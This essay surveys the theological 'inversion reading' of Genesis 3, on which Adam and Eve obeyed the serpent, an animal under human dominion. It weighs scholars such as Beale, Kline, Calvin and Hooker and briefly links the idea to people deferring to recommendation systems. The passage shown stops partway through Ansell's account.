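# The Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule, and its application to artificial intelligence

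## What does it mean to say that Adam and Eve obeyed a creature they were meant to rule?

Genesis is the first book of the Jewish and Christian Bibles. Its first three chapters tell how God made the world, settled the first man and woman, Adam and Eve, in a garden, and drove them out after they ate fruit he had forbidden. Christians call their disobedience the Fall. Encyclopedia of The Bible's *The Fall* describes it as the event by which they lost the "estate of integrity" in which God created them. The usual account of what they did wrong starts from the command they broke, which was not to eat from one tree.

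Some interpreters add a second charge, that Adam and Eve took direction from a creature they were meant to direct. The serpent that made the case for eating the fruit was an animal, and God had placed the animals under human rule. We can call this interpretation the inversion reading, because it holds that the couple inverted the created order, the ranking in which God comes first, then humans, then the other creatures.

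### The story

On the sixth day of creation in Genesis 1, God makes the land animals and then makes human beings "in our image, in our likeness" (1:26; New International Version, Bible Gateway, 2011) so that they may rule the fish, the birds, the livestock, the wild animals and the creatures that move along the ground. Two verses later he blesses them, tells them to fill the earth and subdue it, and again gives them rule over the animals, now including "every living creature that moves on the ground" (1:28). Theologians call this rule dominion and understand it as rule on God's behalf. It has limits from the start, since God gives humans plants to eat (1:29–30) and doesn't permit them to eat animals until chapter 9, after the Flood.

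Chapter 2 retells the making of humans in more detail and in a different order. God forms a man from dust, plants a garden in Eden and puts him there "to work it and take care of it" (2:15; other translations have "keep it"). God lets him eat from any tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and warns him that he will die if he eats from that one. God then says that the man should not be alone. He brings the animals and birds to the man, who names each one (2:19-20), but none of them is a fitting partner, so God makes a woman from the man's rib. The man therefore received the prohibition before the woman existed, and the narrator doesn't say how she learned of it.

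Chapter 3 opens with the serpent, "more crafty than any of the wild animals the Lord God had made" (3:1). It asks the woman whether God really forbade them every tree in the garden. She answers that God forbade only the tree in the middle, which they must not eat from or even touch, or they will die. (God's command to the man in chapter 2 doesn't mention touching.) The serpent denies that they will die and says God forbade the fruit because he knows it will open their eyes and make them like him, knowing good and evil. The woman finds the fruit good to eat, pleasant to look at and desirable for wisdom, and she eats it. She gives some to her husband, who is with her, and he eats it too (3:6). The serpent never tells either of them to eat.

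Their eyes do open, and they see that they are naked. They sew fig leaves together and hide. When God questions them, the man blames the woman, and the woman says the serpent deceived her. God sentences the serpent first, without questioning it. It will be cursed beyond all livestock and wild animals, crawl on its belly, eat dust, and live at enmity with the woman and her offspring (3:14-15). The woman will bear children in pain, and her husband "will rule over you" (3:16). Because the man listened to his wife and ate, he will labour on cursed ground until he returns to the dust he came from (3:17-19).

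### Image and dominion

Much of the inversion reading's force comes from one interpretation of the "image of God", a phrase whose meaning interpreters have debated for some two thousand years. In *The Liberating Image?*, the Old Testament scholar J. Richard Middleton (1994) defines the image as "the royal function or office of human beings as God's representatives and agents", with power from God to share in governing the earth and its creatures. On this view, which scholars call the functional view, the image is a role humans hold and can be explained without any special human trait.

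This view has two main rivals. On the older one, dominant in Christian theology until recent times, the image of God is a capacity that humans have and animals lack, usually identified as reason. On the other, which the Swiss theologian Karl Barth did most to spread in the twentieth century, the image is a relationship, in that humans can hear and answer God and live in relation to one another.

Middleton's case rests partly on Genesis 1, where God acts as a king, ruling by decree and addressing a heavenly court ("let us make"), and where the commission to rule comes directly after the mention of the image. The rest of the case comes from Israel's neighbours. Middleton (2015) explains in *Image of God* that Egyptians and Mesopotamians called certain kings the "image" of a god, meaning that the god governed the nation through them. Genesis extends that standing to the whole human race. By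 1994 he thought this view was close to a consensus among Old Testament scholars. He had guessed that perhaps 85 per cent of them agreed, until he read a survey of a century's research that put the figure considerably higher.

The biblical scholar James Barr was less satisfied with the functional view, though in a lecture, Gifford Archives' *The Image of God and Natural Theology*, he granted that it was probably the most influential one and that it suits Genesis 1 and Psalm 8 well. But in Genesis 5:3 Adam fathers a son "in his likeness, like his image", which sounds much more like family resemblance than an office. Barr thought the view also fits badly with Genesis 9:6, where God forbids murder because he made humans in his image. Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, reports a different objection from disability theology, that if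 the image is a function, people who cannot perform the function seem to have less of the image.

The inversion reading depends little on what "image" means, because God explicitly grants humans dominion in Genesis 1:26 and 1:28. The functional view adds that humans rule as God's deputies. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) takes the same line in its note on 1:26, which says that human dominion "promotes the rule of God over the universe". A deputy who takes instructions from one of his own subjects has certainly failed the king, and perhaps his subjects too.

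The functional view also makes rank a matter of appointment. The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as placing human distinctiveness in God's election of humans and the task he gives them, and no longer in their mental powers. This partly answers the complaint from disability theology, since a person can hold an appointment without being good at the work. It also means that the serpent's craftiness gives it no claim to direct anyone. Those who identify the image of God with reason have more difficulty denying that claim, because a serpent that can out-argue a human seems to have a fair amount of what was supposed to set humans above it.

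The inversion reading doesn't require dominion to be harsh, either. "Rule" and "subdue" sound violent to modern readers, but Middleton argues that in their ancient setting they meant the hard work of farming, herding and the other arts of civilisation. Mesopotamian kings were in charge of the irrigation that crops depended on, and he uses this to connect the royal commission of chapter 1 with the gardening of 2:15. If he is right, the man who tends Eden is already exercising dominion there.

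### The argument in steps

A compact statement of the inversion reading appears in Christ Over All's *The Deceitful Snake in Genesis 3*, an extract from a book by the theologian Andy Naselli. God commissioned his image-bearers to rule the beasts, Naselli writes, and instead of obeying their King "they followed the snake". He quotes the New Testament scholar G. K. Beale, for whom Adam should have judged and killed the serpent under the mandate of 1:28. Instead, in Beale's words, the serpent "ended up ruling over Adam and Eve". Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

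1. God gave humans rule over the animals.
2. The serpent was an animal.
3. Adam and Eve acted on the serpent's word against God's.
4. Whoever acts on another's word against that of a rightful superior accepts the other as an authority.
5. So Adam and Eve put themselves under a creature that God had put under them.

Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A king who acts on a bad tip from his groom has listened to the wrong man, but that alone does not show that he has made the groom his master.

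All four premises are open to dispute, though not in the same way. Everyone accepts that God grants humans dominion in chapter 1, but interpreters can dispute whether that grant may be applied to chapter 3. Barr, in the Gifford Archives lecture, observed that most modern readers take chapter 1 as a "self-contained story", distinct from the one in chapters 2 and 3. Scholars have long assigned chapter 1 to priestly writers of a later period, although Middleton noted in 1994 that agreement about the sources of these books had badly eroded. Those who favour a canonical reading, which takes a passage as part of the finished Bible whatever its sources, can join the chapters. Others will look for dominion in chapter 2 itself, where the man gardens and names the animals but no verb of ruling appears. Whether the naming implies rule is also contested, and Arthur Walker-Jones argues that it marks the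 animals as kin. Psephizo's *What does the rise of artificial intelligence tell us about being human?* accepts human rule as delegated authority, but it places the great divide in Genesis 1 between the Creator and everything he created, with humans and animals on the same side. On that reading humans still rank above animals, but the gap between them is much smaller.

Genesis 3:1 supports reading the serpent as an animal. University of Virginia's *Genesis 3.1* translates the Hebrew as "the shrewdest of all the wild beasts", which includes the serpent among them. Later tradition complicates this. Naselli, in the same Christ Over All extract, holds that the serpent was a beast God had made and also that it was Satan, who somehow used a snake's body. If a fallen angel was speaking, the voice the couple followed did not belong, or did not belong only, to a creature they had been told to rule.

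The woman believed the serpent, or at least stopped believing what God had told her husband, and she says she ate because it deceived her. But the serpent gave her no order, and she inspected the tree and drew her own conclusion. The man's case gives even less support to the idea that they obeyed the serpent. When God sentences him, the charge in the Hebrew is that he "listened to the voice" of his wife, and translators' notes in Biblia's *Genesis 3:17* and TIPs' *Translation commentary on Genesis 3:17* take the idiom to mean that he obeyed her. So the chapter does contain the language of obeying a creature, but the creature is human. An interpreter who wants Adam to have obeyed the serpent must say that its direction reached him through her.

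A rival account of the sin challenges premise 4, the step from following the serpent to being subject to it. On the autonomy reading, Adam and Eve claimed for themselves God's right to decide good and evil. Bible Gateway's *The fall of man (3:1-24)* says that man "becomes his own authority", and people who are their own authority seem to have no master, serpent or otherwise. But the commentary also has man choosing the serpent's path in the same sentence in which he seizes God's prerogatives. The two are consistent, because someone can be manipulated into declaring independence. Still, the autonomy reading shows that a defender of the inversion reading has to argue for the subjection, since the couple's being persuaded is not enough to establish it.

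### Deference and recommendation systems

Deference means replacing one's own judgment on a question with another's, without weighing the reasons oneself. A driver defers to a navigation app by turning left because it shows a left turn, without considering the road signs. A recommendation system is software that selects and ranks what a person sees, such as posts, videos, products or job candidates. A streaming service uses one to choose its row of suggested films.

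The two often occur together, but they don't have to, since a viewer can ignore every suggested film. Dorobantu lists social media feeds, music and film suggestions, bank lending and the choice of medical procedures among the parts of life that algorithms already largely govern. He expects people to hand over more such decisions willingly because they like the convenience, even when losing decision-making power bothers them.

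Some religious writers connect Genesis 3 with the habit of deferring to an AI system about what to believe or do. They reason that humans made the system to serve them, so it ranks below the people who follow it, as the serpent does on the inversion reading. In their view, a person who defers to it has changed places with something that God put in human charge.

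## How do interpreters draw this reading from Genesis?

Interpreters have to infer the charge that Adam and Eve submitted to a creature they should have ruled, because no verse in Genesis contains it. When God sentences the man, he mentions the wife's voice and the fruit, and when he sentences the serpent, his only explanation is "because you have done this" (3:14). Interpreters rely on smaller details, such as a recurring phrase or a verb with two meanings, and some of these support the reading better than others.

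### The serpent among the animals

This reading depends on the serpent being one of the animals God put under human rule. In *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent* (2001), the theologian Nicholas Ansell traces the serpent to the sixth day of creation, when God makes livestock, wild animals and "creatures that move along the ground" (1:24-25). He puts the serpent in the last group because God sentences it to crawl on its belly, and he notes that God mentions such creatures both times he grants dominion (1:26 and 1:28). The New Testament scholar Benjamin Gladd, in his Credo Magazine essay *Exchanging Truth for a Lie*, reaches the same conclusion from 3:1 alone. The narrator there compares the serpent with the wild animals God had made, and since Adam and Eve were to rule the created world, Gladd infers that they were to rule the serpent. He rightly calls this an implication, as the verse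 does not state it.

The serpent's link to chapter 1 is looser in Hebrew than it looks in English. The wild animals in 3:1 are "beasts of the field", as in 2:19-20, where God forms the animals and the man names them, but chapter 1 calls them "beasts of the earth". The standard Hebrew text of 1:26 also leaves wild animals out of the list of what humans will rule. The New International Version supplies them from an ancient Syriac translation. So anyone who wants to tie the serpent to the grant of dominion by its wording, and not just by common sense, has to rely on the crawling creatures in 1:26.

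Interpreters disagree about whether the serpent crawled before God cursed it. Naselli, in the extract at Christ Over All, thinks God may first have given it legs and wings, in which case it did not yet crawl when it spoke to the woman. Ansell thinks it had always crawled, and that God's sentence put it back in its place, as Adam and Eve should already have done. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* (2026), a blog post that collects commentators' remarks on these verses, quotes H. L. Ellison's similar view that the snake's natural way of moving became a reminder of what it had done.

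The inversion reading depends little on whether the serpent had legs. The Hebrew verb behind "moves on the ground" in 1:28 is broad enough to include a snake with legs. In 7:21 the narrator uses it for the birds, livestock and wild animals that die in the Flood. The strongest part of the case is that the serpent falls within human dominion, if a reader accepts that chapter 1 bears on chapter 3.

### Naming

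Some interpreters find dominion in chapter 2 itself, in the naming of the animals (2:19-20). Ellison, in a book hosted by Gospel Studies, treats the naming as an exercise of authority and lists biblical parallels: Pharaoh gives Joseph a new name (41:45), kings of Egypt and Babylon rename the kings of Judah they install, and a Babylonian official renames Daniel and his friends. Victor Hamilton, quoted in *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?*, calls the naming the first fulfilment of God's directive to rule the animals.

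George Ramsey disputed this in a 1988 article on name-giving in Genesis. He argued that people who give names show discernment, by recognising what a thing is or what has just happened, and do not claim control over what they name. His strongest counterexample is Hagar, a slave who gives God a name in 16:13 without gaining authority over him.

Ramsey seems right about naming in general. Ellison's parallels also differ from the scene in Eden. In each of them, a powerful man shows he is in charge by replacing a name that somebody already had, but the animals had no names to replace. A defender can still reply that this particular scene looks official, because God brings the animals to the man and lets the names he chooses stand. But that shows that God trusted the man's judgment about the animals, which is close to Ramsey's point.

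The inversion reading is compatible with Ramsey's view of naming. If naming the animals meant discerning what they were, then the man already knew the serpent's kind, and had found no fit partner among the animals, before one of them offered advice. That makes his failure to object look worse, whether or not naming was an act of rule. Arthur Walker-Jones's view that naming marks the animals as kin is a bigger problem for anyone who needs chapter 2 to rank humans above animals. Readers who accept the explicit grant of dominion in 1:28 don't need the naming, and their case may be stronger without it, since the man later names the woman too.

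### Guarding the garden

God puts the man in Eden "to work it and take care of it" (2:15). The second verb, *shamar*, can also mean "guard", and much recent evangelical scholarship reads it that way. Beale (2005) makes the case for this reading in *Eden, the Temple, and the Church's Mission in the New Creation*, as part of a larger argument that Eden was the first temple. He observes that when the two verbs of 2:15 appear together later in the Old Testament, they refer either to Israelites who serve God and keep his word, or to priests who serve in the temple and guard it from unclean things. He concludes that Adam was a priest with a sanctuary to protect, and that he failed and lost the post when he let in an unclean serpent. God then stationed cherubim, winged heavenly beings, to "guard" (*shamar* again) the way to the tree of life (3:24).

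Beale gives eight other reasons for thinking of Eden as a temple. The verb for God's walking in the garden (3:8) recurs for his presence in the tabernacle, the tent that served as Israel's sanctuary before it had a temple. Eden's entrance faced east, as the temple's did. The lampstand in Israel's sanctuary looked like a small tree, and Beale suggests it was modeled on the tree of life. Carved flowers, palms and pomegranates decorated Solomon's temple. The prophet Ezekiel speaks of Eden as a holy mountain with "sanctuaries" (28:13-18). The Gospel Coalition's *The Temple in Biblical Theology* repeats the charge that Adam let in an unclean serpent. Gladd, in the Credo Magazine essay, notes the irony that Adam and Eve, who should have expelled the serpent, were themselves expelled.

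The parallels between Eden and the temple are numerous enough to take seriously, but they don't settle what the man was supposed to do about the serpent. By Beale's own count, about ten of the later passages that pair the two verbs concern Israelites and God's word, not the defense of a sanctuary. The first verb also has a plain farming sense in the same story. Before God makes the man, there is nobody "to work the ground" (2:5), and God later sends him out of Eden to do that (3:23). Beale notes that Kline saw priestly overtones only in the guarding. The surrounding verses are good evidence for reading 2:15 as a description of gardening.

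The theologian Paul Henebury attacks the guarding reading more broadly in SharperIron's *The Creation Narrative*. God had just called everything he made "very good", so Henebury asks what there was to guard against. He thinks a fence round a garden is "attractive and orderly" and hardly proof of danger outside. He also accuses Beale of moving Adam's sin from eating the fruit to failing to guard the garden. Henebury cites James Hamilton, who favours Beale's view and accepts that Adam should have subdued the serpent, but calls this a judgment "that the text does not explicitly describe".

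A reader who signs as JSB replied to him in the comments that God gave the command to subdue and rule when all was well, and that it became relevant to the serpent when the serpent began to contradict God. A duty can exist before anyone needs to perform it. This is a good defense of the argument from dominion, because humans were to rule the animals whether or not any animal misbehaved. It also partly supports the argument from guarding, since watchmen are sometimes posted to quiet places.

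The guarding reading has further difficulties that don't depend on Henebury's premise about a perfect world. God brought the animals to the man in 2:19, after settling him in the garden, so the serpent may have been a resident rather than an intruder. When God lists the man's offences in 3:17, he doesn't include letting anything into the garden. The serpent's uncleanness also comes from food and purity laws that God gives Israel much later in the story. The inversion reading doesn't depend on the man having been a guard, though it is somewhat stronger if he was.

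### Where the order turns over

Those who hold the inversion reading disagree about when the inversion took place. Meredith Kline, an American Old Testament scholar, placed it in the woman's conversation with the serpent, before anyone touched the fruit. In his comment on 3:2-3, quoted in *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?*, he says she went wrong as soon as she debated with the serpent. By doing so, he says, she "accepted Satan's violation of the law of God's kingdom", the law that placed all visible things under human rule.

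Kline (2012), in *Prologue, Lecture 21*, calls the eating of the fruit "just an anti-climax". He argues that by the time the woman picks it, the couple have already failed by omission in three areas of duty. They have let the serpent bypass the husband, whom Kline regards as the head of the family. They have let an animal act as "the equal or even the superior to man" without challenging it. Worst of all, as guardians of a holy place, they have welcomed the serpent when they should have kept it out.

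Obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule is a strange description of the one act God had forbidden, which was eating from the tree. Ansell objects that the couple break their covenant with God by eating, not by talking to a fellow creature. God asks the man whether he has eaten from the tree (3:11) and never asks about the conversation with the snake. Kline does have a point about the woman's reply, though, because she answers the serpent's question about God's command as though the serpent were entitled to an explanation. The Aquila Report's *Snake or Seraph?* also describes the serpent as the humans' teacher and superior in this scene, but takes that as a sign that the creature was really an angel.

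Kline has a separate argument that the couple changed masters. In 3:15 God says he will put enmity between the serpent and the woman. Kline infers that they had been at peace, under a pact that God is now breaking up, and that the couple had thrown off their allegiance to God by making it. This would support the weak step in the inversion reading, from following the serpent's word to being under its authority. But the inference is not secure, because God could put enmity between two parties who had merely been on speaking terms. Kline also insists that God is addressing Satan in this verse, not the snake. The two halves of his charge therefore concern different beings, because the law the couple broke was about animals and their new master was a fallen angel.

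Beale emphasises judgment. In the passage Naselli quotes at Christ Over All, the serpent comes to rule the couple "by persuading them with deceptive words". Beale also thinks Adam had the authority to try the serpent, which matters because persuading someone does not by itself amount to ruling them. SharperIron quotes another line from the same 2011 book, in which Adam should have recognised that the serpent was evil and judged it in God's name "at the place of the judgment tree". If Adam was meant to judge the serpent but let it persuade him to join in its crime, it seems fair to say that the serpent was now ruling him. This supports the step from persuasion to rule better than anything in the dialogue itself, but it depends on a commission to judge, which God never explicitly gives Adam.

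Jerome Walsh found the inversion in the story's structure. His 1977 article on Genesis 2–3 divides the story into seven scenes that mirror one another around the eating, and Gordon Wenham adopted the scheme in his 1987 commentary. On this account, the story begins with an order of God, man, woman and animal, which is reversed by the eating and restored by God's judgments. *Genesis, Session 3B, The Garden Story, Part 1*, an AI-generated digest of a lecture by the Old Testament scholar Kenneth Mathews, describes the reversal and restoration. In chapter 3 the order runs from serpent to woman to man to God. God's judgments then put the serpent under the woman's offspring and the woman under her husband, while labour and death bring the man back under God.

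God passes sentence in the reversed order, serpent first and man last, so the restoration lies in what the sentences impose. Kline explains that God questions the man first to honour the authority structure that Satan had subverted, then passes sentence in the order in which the sin arose.

Genesis supports at least part of this pattern, since the serpent speaks to the woman and the woman gives the fruit to the man. The pattern fits less well at the top, where the couple disregard God's instructions but nobody gives him any. The starting order of God, man, woman and animal is also a problem. In chapter 2 God makes the man, then the animals, then the woman, so if sequence determined rank, the animals would come between the two humans. The ranking must therefore rest on something else. For the animals, the obvious candidate is the grant of dominion in chapter 1. For the woman, interpreters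 look elsewhere and disagree about what they find.

### Older statements

Interpreters noticed that the couple took advice from an animal long before modern literary analysis. In the late fourth century John Chrysostom, a preacher in Antioch and later archbishop of Constantinople, imagined in his homilies on Genesis how God might explain the woman's punishment to her. In this speech, God had given her control of everything along with her husband, as his equal, but she abandoned her equal to talk with the serpent and took its advice, so God now made her husband her master. Chrysostom was mainly explaining why wives are subject to husbands, and he believed the devil was using the serpent as his instrument. He doesn't argue that the serpent became her ruler, but he treats her acceptance of its advice as an abuse of her share in dominion.

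In his 1554 commentary on Genesis 3:1, John Calvin accused Adam and Eve of gross ingratitude. They knew that God had put the animals under them, yet they let one of these subjects lead them into rebellion. Calvin thought they should have punished the serpent, but they instead made themselves subject to it, against all lawful order. His comment contains the full inversion reading, including the claim that Adam and Eve failed in their duty to judge the serpent, which Beale would press some 450 years later.

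Henebury suspects that the modern picture of Adam subduing the serpent owes too much to ancient Near Eastern creation myths. Whether or not that is true of Beale, the basic charge that humans obeyed a creature they were meant to rule can't depend on those myths. The charge's age doesn't make it correct, but Calvin reached it from Genesis 1 and Genesis 3, both of which he attributed to Moses, with no Mesopotamian tablets to consult.

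### If two writers wrote the two chapters

Source critics, who try to separate the documents behind the finished books of the Bible, disagree with Calvin about who wrote Genesis. They usually hold that priestly writers composed chapter 1 after the Eden story. If so, the Eden writer had probably never read the grant of dominion in 1:28 and could hardly have meant his story as a breach of it.

One response is that his intentions don't decide the matter. Ansell reads Genesis 3 first in the light of chapters 1 and 2, then within Genesis, then within the first five books of the Bible. He says his concern is with the message of the Bible as a whole, and he doesn't think that message can be reduced to what its authors believed or what their sources contained. He compares the source critics to people who investigate the phrase "the full Monty", which some trace to Field Marshal Montgomery's breakfasts.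 They may be right about its origin, but anyone who wants to know what the phrase means now has to see the film of that name. Ansell does not dismiss historical questions, but he thinks they shouldn't displace the story that readers have.

This is a reasonable way to read a deliberately compiled book. Whoever placed chapter 1 before the garden story ensured that readers would know about human dominion before they met the serpent. But the reply turns the inversion reading into a claim about what the finished Bible means, so its defenders can no longer present it as what the storyteller had in mind. That may be enough for Jews and Christians who regard the finished book as Scripture. Historians of ancient Israel have less reason to be satisfied, and the canonical reading gives them no argument that they should be.

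Interpreters who read the garden story separately from chapter 1 can still find a disorder in it, though a milder one. God makes the animals because the man needs a helper, but the man finds none of them suitable (2:18-20). In the next chapter one of these animals, which the narrator introduces with the same phrase, helps the couple interpret God's command. An animal unfit to be the man's partner is a poor choice of adviser. But to say that the humans obeyed a creature they were meant to rule, an interpreter needs a passage that gives them that rule, and the clear one is 1:28.

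### Whether the man must outrank the woman

The order of God, man, woman and animal appeals to those who believe that God gave husbands authority over wives. In a sermon on SermonAudio, the preacher argues that Adam's authority was part of creation before anyone sinned, because God made Adam first, took Eve from him and called her his helper, and because the authority structure of Genesis 2–3 rests on that order. According to a study note at Bible Gateway, the temptation attacks the same order. Satan bypasses the man and tempts the woman to usurp his authority, and God then holds the husband accountable for obeying her. On this view, the Fall inverts the order twice, first when the serpent directs the woman and then when the woman directs the man.

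Egalitarian scholars reject the claim that God ranked man above woman at creation. They can point out that in 1:26-28 God gives dominion to male and female together and does not mention either ruling the other. The Hebrew word for "helper" does not show that the woman ranks below the man, since biblical writers often use it of God. The man's naming of her does not show this either. Phyllis Trible, in a 1978 book on the Bible and sexuality, noted that the word "name" appears when the man names the animals but not when he first calls his companion "woman" (2:23). It is first used for her in 3:20, after the couple have sinned. Trible sees the husband's rule in 3:16 as part of the damage rather than the original design. Mathews, at least according to the digest of his lecture, sees the same verse as restoring proper order.

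The dispute is sharpest over 3:17, where God curses the ground because the man "listened to" his wife and ate. Translators' notes suggest that the Hebrew idiom means he obeyed her. Ansell argues that the man was at fault for listening to his wife while ignoring what God had told him. On this reading, the verse does not imply that obeying her was wrong because she ranked below him, or that husbands should distrust their wives. Genesis 21:12 strongly supports Ansell. There God uses an almost identical idiom in telling Abraham to listen to his wife Sarah and do whatever she says, so God can't have thought it wrong in itself for a man to obey his wife.

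The same argument creates a problem for the inversion reading that its defenders don't always notice. If listening to a wife is wrong only when it means disobeying God, then perhaps the same is true of listening to a serpent, and the serpent's lower rank adds nothing to the offence. Ansell accepts something very like this. He thinks creatures can be a source of real wisdom, and that Adam and Eve went wrong by turning to the serpent in a way that turned them from God. A defender can answer that God explicitly gave humans rule over animals but gave men no such rule over women before 3:16. That preserves the ranking of humans over animals, but it would take a further argument to show that the ranking makes the disobedience worse, or a different sort of wrong.

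The human-animal inversion does not depend on the male-female one. Without a ranking of the sexes, the order is still God, humans, animals. In chapter 3 an animal still leads the humans to set aside God's word, and in 3:15 God still promises that the woman's offspring will crush the serpent's head. Kline, who believed in male headship, listed the failure of dominion separately from the failure of headship. Chrysostom held that the woman was the man's equal until God sentenced her, and Calvin that she had been under him from the beginning, but both could blame her for listening to the serpent.

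Without the fourfold order, the reading can't easily explain the man's part. In that order, the serpent's direction reaches him through his wife, and at each step someone follows an inferior. An interpreter who drops the order has to connect the man with the serpent more directly. There is some evidence for this connection. The serpent's "you" is plural in Hebrew throughout the conversation, as if it were addressing both the man and the woman, and he was with her when she ate. But the narrator never reports that he heard the serpent or believed it. The woman says that the serpent deceived her, whereas the man, when asked to account for himself, doesn't mention it.

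## How could obeying a creature give it power over people?

Adam and Eve take the serpent's word once, and Genesis never reports that they spoke to it again. God humbles the serpent by condemning it to crawl and eat dust. Even if the couple submitted to the serpent while they listened, interpreters still have to explain how heeding it once could leave people under a lasting power. Those who try often appeal to idolatry, which means giving a created thing the trust or allegiance that people owe to God. They argue that a creature has no authority over people to begin with, but that people can give it some by trusting it as they should trust God.

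### Serving the creature

In his letter to the Romans (1:18-32), the apostle Paul explains how humanity went wrong. People could have known God from what he had made, but they refused to honour or thank him. They claimed to be wise but became fools. They exchanged God's glory for images of a human being, birds, animals and reptiles, and they "worshiped and served created things rather than the Creator" (1:25). Paul doesn't mention Adam, Eden or the serpent in this passage.

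Morna Hooker (1960), in *Adam in Romans i*, argued that Paul had Adam in mind anyway. She began with Romans 1:23, where people, in the literal Greek, exchange God's glory for "the likeness of the image" of a human being and of animals. Commentators had long struggled to explain why Paul used both nouns, which seem to mean the same thing. C. K. Barrett had suggested that the repetition stressed how shadowy the substitute was. But Genesis 1:26 also pairs the two ideas, when God makes humans in his image and likeness.

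Paul was also adapting a line from Psalm 106 about the golden calf that Israel worshipped at Mount Sinai. In the psalm, the people exchange their glory for the likeness of an ox that eats grass. Paul adds the word "image", replaces the ox with a human being and three kinds of animal, and lists the animals in the order of their creation in Genesis 1. The theologian Peter Leithart, in Theopolis Institute's *Adam in Romans 1* (2003), counted this among the most persuasive parts of Hooker's article, because the changes link the psalm to the story of creation.

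Other parallels come from the garden. Scriptural Mormonism's *Note on Romans 1:22-23* (2023) quotes Sang-Won Son's summary of the evidence, which links the fools who claimed to be wise to the woman who wanted the fruit for wisdom. Son also points out that Paul writes "man" in the singular and the animals in the plural. Paul may therefore mean one particular man, the fallen Adam, whose image people bear, as Paul says in 1 Corinthians 15:49. In *Genesis 3 in the Letter to the Romans* (1980), Milne adds that Paul's sinners know they deserve death (Romans 1:32), as Adam did when he ate.

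The inversion reading depends most on the parallel with Romans 1:25, where people exchange the truth about God for a lie and serve a creature in place of the Creator. If Paul was thinking of Eden, the lie is the serpent's assurance that the couple would not die, and the creature is the serpent. Nobody in Eden bows down to it, but Paul's idea of idolatry, as Milne explains it, is broader and means putting a creature in the Creator's place as the supreme object of affection and fidelity. God had told the couple one thing and the serpent another, and by acting on the serpent's word they gave it the fidelity they owed God. In *All Creation Groaning*, a sermon on Genesis 1 and Romans 8, Hooker similarly says that men and women listened to a snake instead of exercising dominion over the animals.

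Some scholars who find Adam in Romans 1 favour the autonomy reading, on which the creature Adam served was himself, not the serpent. Milne says that Adam rejected God's lordship for a life centred on himself. The New Testament scholar James Dunn, as summarised by Barkley (2009), finds Adam behind the whole passage because Adam fell through wanting to be free of his Creator.

### Objections to finding Eden in Romans

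Hooker's critics object most strongly to her attempt to match the whole course of Paul's argument to Eden. Paul moves from idolatry to sexual sin and then to general wickedness. Genesis 3 has no obvious sexual sin, so she drew on rabbinic traditions that linked the Fall with sexual desire. In one of these, the serpent wanted to kill Adam and marry Eve. The collections that preserve such stories date from centuries after Paul, and Milne objects that neither Genesis nor Paul presents the Fall this way. He thinks Paul mentions sexual sin simply because, as a Jewish Christian, he regarded it as an outstanding example of where idolatry leads.

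Leithart returned to Hooker's article in *Adam in Romans 1* (Theopolis Institute, 2009) with two criticisms. Hooker noticed the link with Psalm 106 but did not say that Paul is describing Israel's fall at Sinai as well as Adam's. She also stopped too early in Genesis, because Cain murders his brother after Adam's fall, and the "sons of God" take human wives in chapter 6. Leithart thinks these three falls explain Paul's sequence better than Adam's alone.

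The second criticism leaves the inversion reading largely intact, because Paul's sequence can still begin with idolatry in Eden. The first is a bigger problem, because the golden calf never spoke and Israel served it by worshipping it. If Sinai is Paul's main example of serving a creature, his point has little to do with taking a creature's advice.

Paul may also have had another model. The Wisdom of Solomon, a Jewish book written in Greek not long before his time, traces every kind of wrongdoing to idolatry and includes a list of vices much like his. Barkley says Paul knew the book and deliberately echoed it. Milne thinks the match is imperfect, because the book's author tends to excuse people for failing to find God through creation and Paul does not. Milne also admits that his own view faces a difficulty, since Genesis 3 concerns one man and Romans 1 concerns humanity. He answers that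 Paul connects the two in Romans 5, and that chapter 1 may deliberately prepare for this.

Paul's changes to the psalm make the echo of Genesis 1 seem hard to deny. The echo of Genesis 3 is fainter, because it rests on a lie and on folly passed off as wisdom, and Paul could have found both elsewhere.

### The empty throne

The biblical scholar Haley Goranson Jacob accepts the first echo and rejects the second. In a 2018 book, quoted at length in Scriptural Mormonism's *Haley Goranson Jacob on Romans 1:23* (2022), she counts five words that Romans 1:23 shares with the Greek text of Genesis 1:26-28, those for bird, reptile, human being, image and, in a slightly different form, likeness. A sixth, for four-footed animals, appears just before them in Genesis 1:24. She concludes that Paul was thinking of the office God gave humanity at creation. In an extract in *Genesis—yes, but which part?* (2022),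 she says most plainly that Paul's subject is humanity's failure to rule as God's deputies, not the first couple's fall into sin.

In Jacob's reading, the glory that people exchanged was their share in God's glory, the "glory and honour" with which God crowns humans in Psalm 8 when he puts everything under their feet. Some later Jewish writers thought that Adam lost a visible radiance, but Jacob thinks Paul means that he lost his royal status. In Romans 5, Paul repeatedly uses the verb "reign" and says that death and sin reigned. Jacob takes this to mean that they took over the rule that humanity had given up.

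Jacob's account explains a lasting power better than Hooker's parallels do, because when humans give up their rule, something else can take it. But the new rulers are sin and death, and the birds and reptiles whose images people worship gain nothing. Jacob therefore supports only half of the claim that the obeyed creature ends up in charge. Her reading also doesn't connect that claim to the serpent, because she thinks the passage does not refer to Genesis 3.

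There are also reasons to doubt that humans abdicated. In Romans 1:23 Paul writes of the glory of "the immortal God". *Adam in Romans i* notes that Jewish interpreters of his day already took the psalm's "their glory" to mean God's own. Jacob can answer that humans shared in God's glory, but the verse does not say so. The Old Testament passages on dominion also do not treat it as lost. After the Flood, God tells Noah's family that every animal will fear them and that "they are given into your hands" (Genesis 9:2). Psalm 8 praises God for human rule as something people still have.

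Paul explains idolaters' continuing bondage as God's act. He says three times that God "gave them over" (1:24, 26, 28), first to their desires, then to shameful passions, and finally to a corrupt mind. Milne takes the verb to describe a judicial process. If so, the power that holds idolaters comes from God's sentence. The creature they trusted may be the occasion for that sentence, but Paul does not say that their trust gave the creature any power of its own.

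### Ansell's account

Ansell says that obeying a creature can give it power over people, and he begins his explanation by clearing the serpent of blame. The Hebrew word that many translators render as "crafty" in Genesis 3:1 is common in Proverbs, where it describes a prudence that readers should want. He argues that the word means the serpent was wise and that it bore the couple no malice. He also argues that it was not a fallen angel, since nothing in the first two chapters suggests that anyone had yet fallen.

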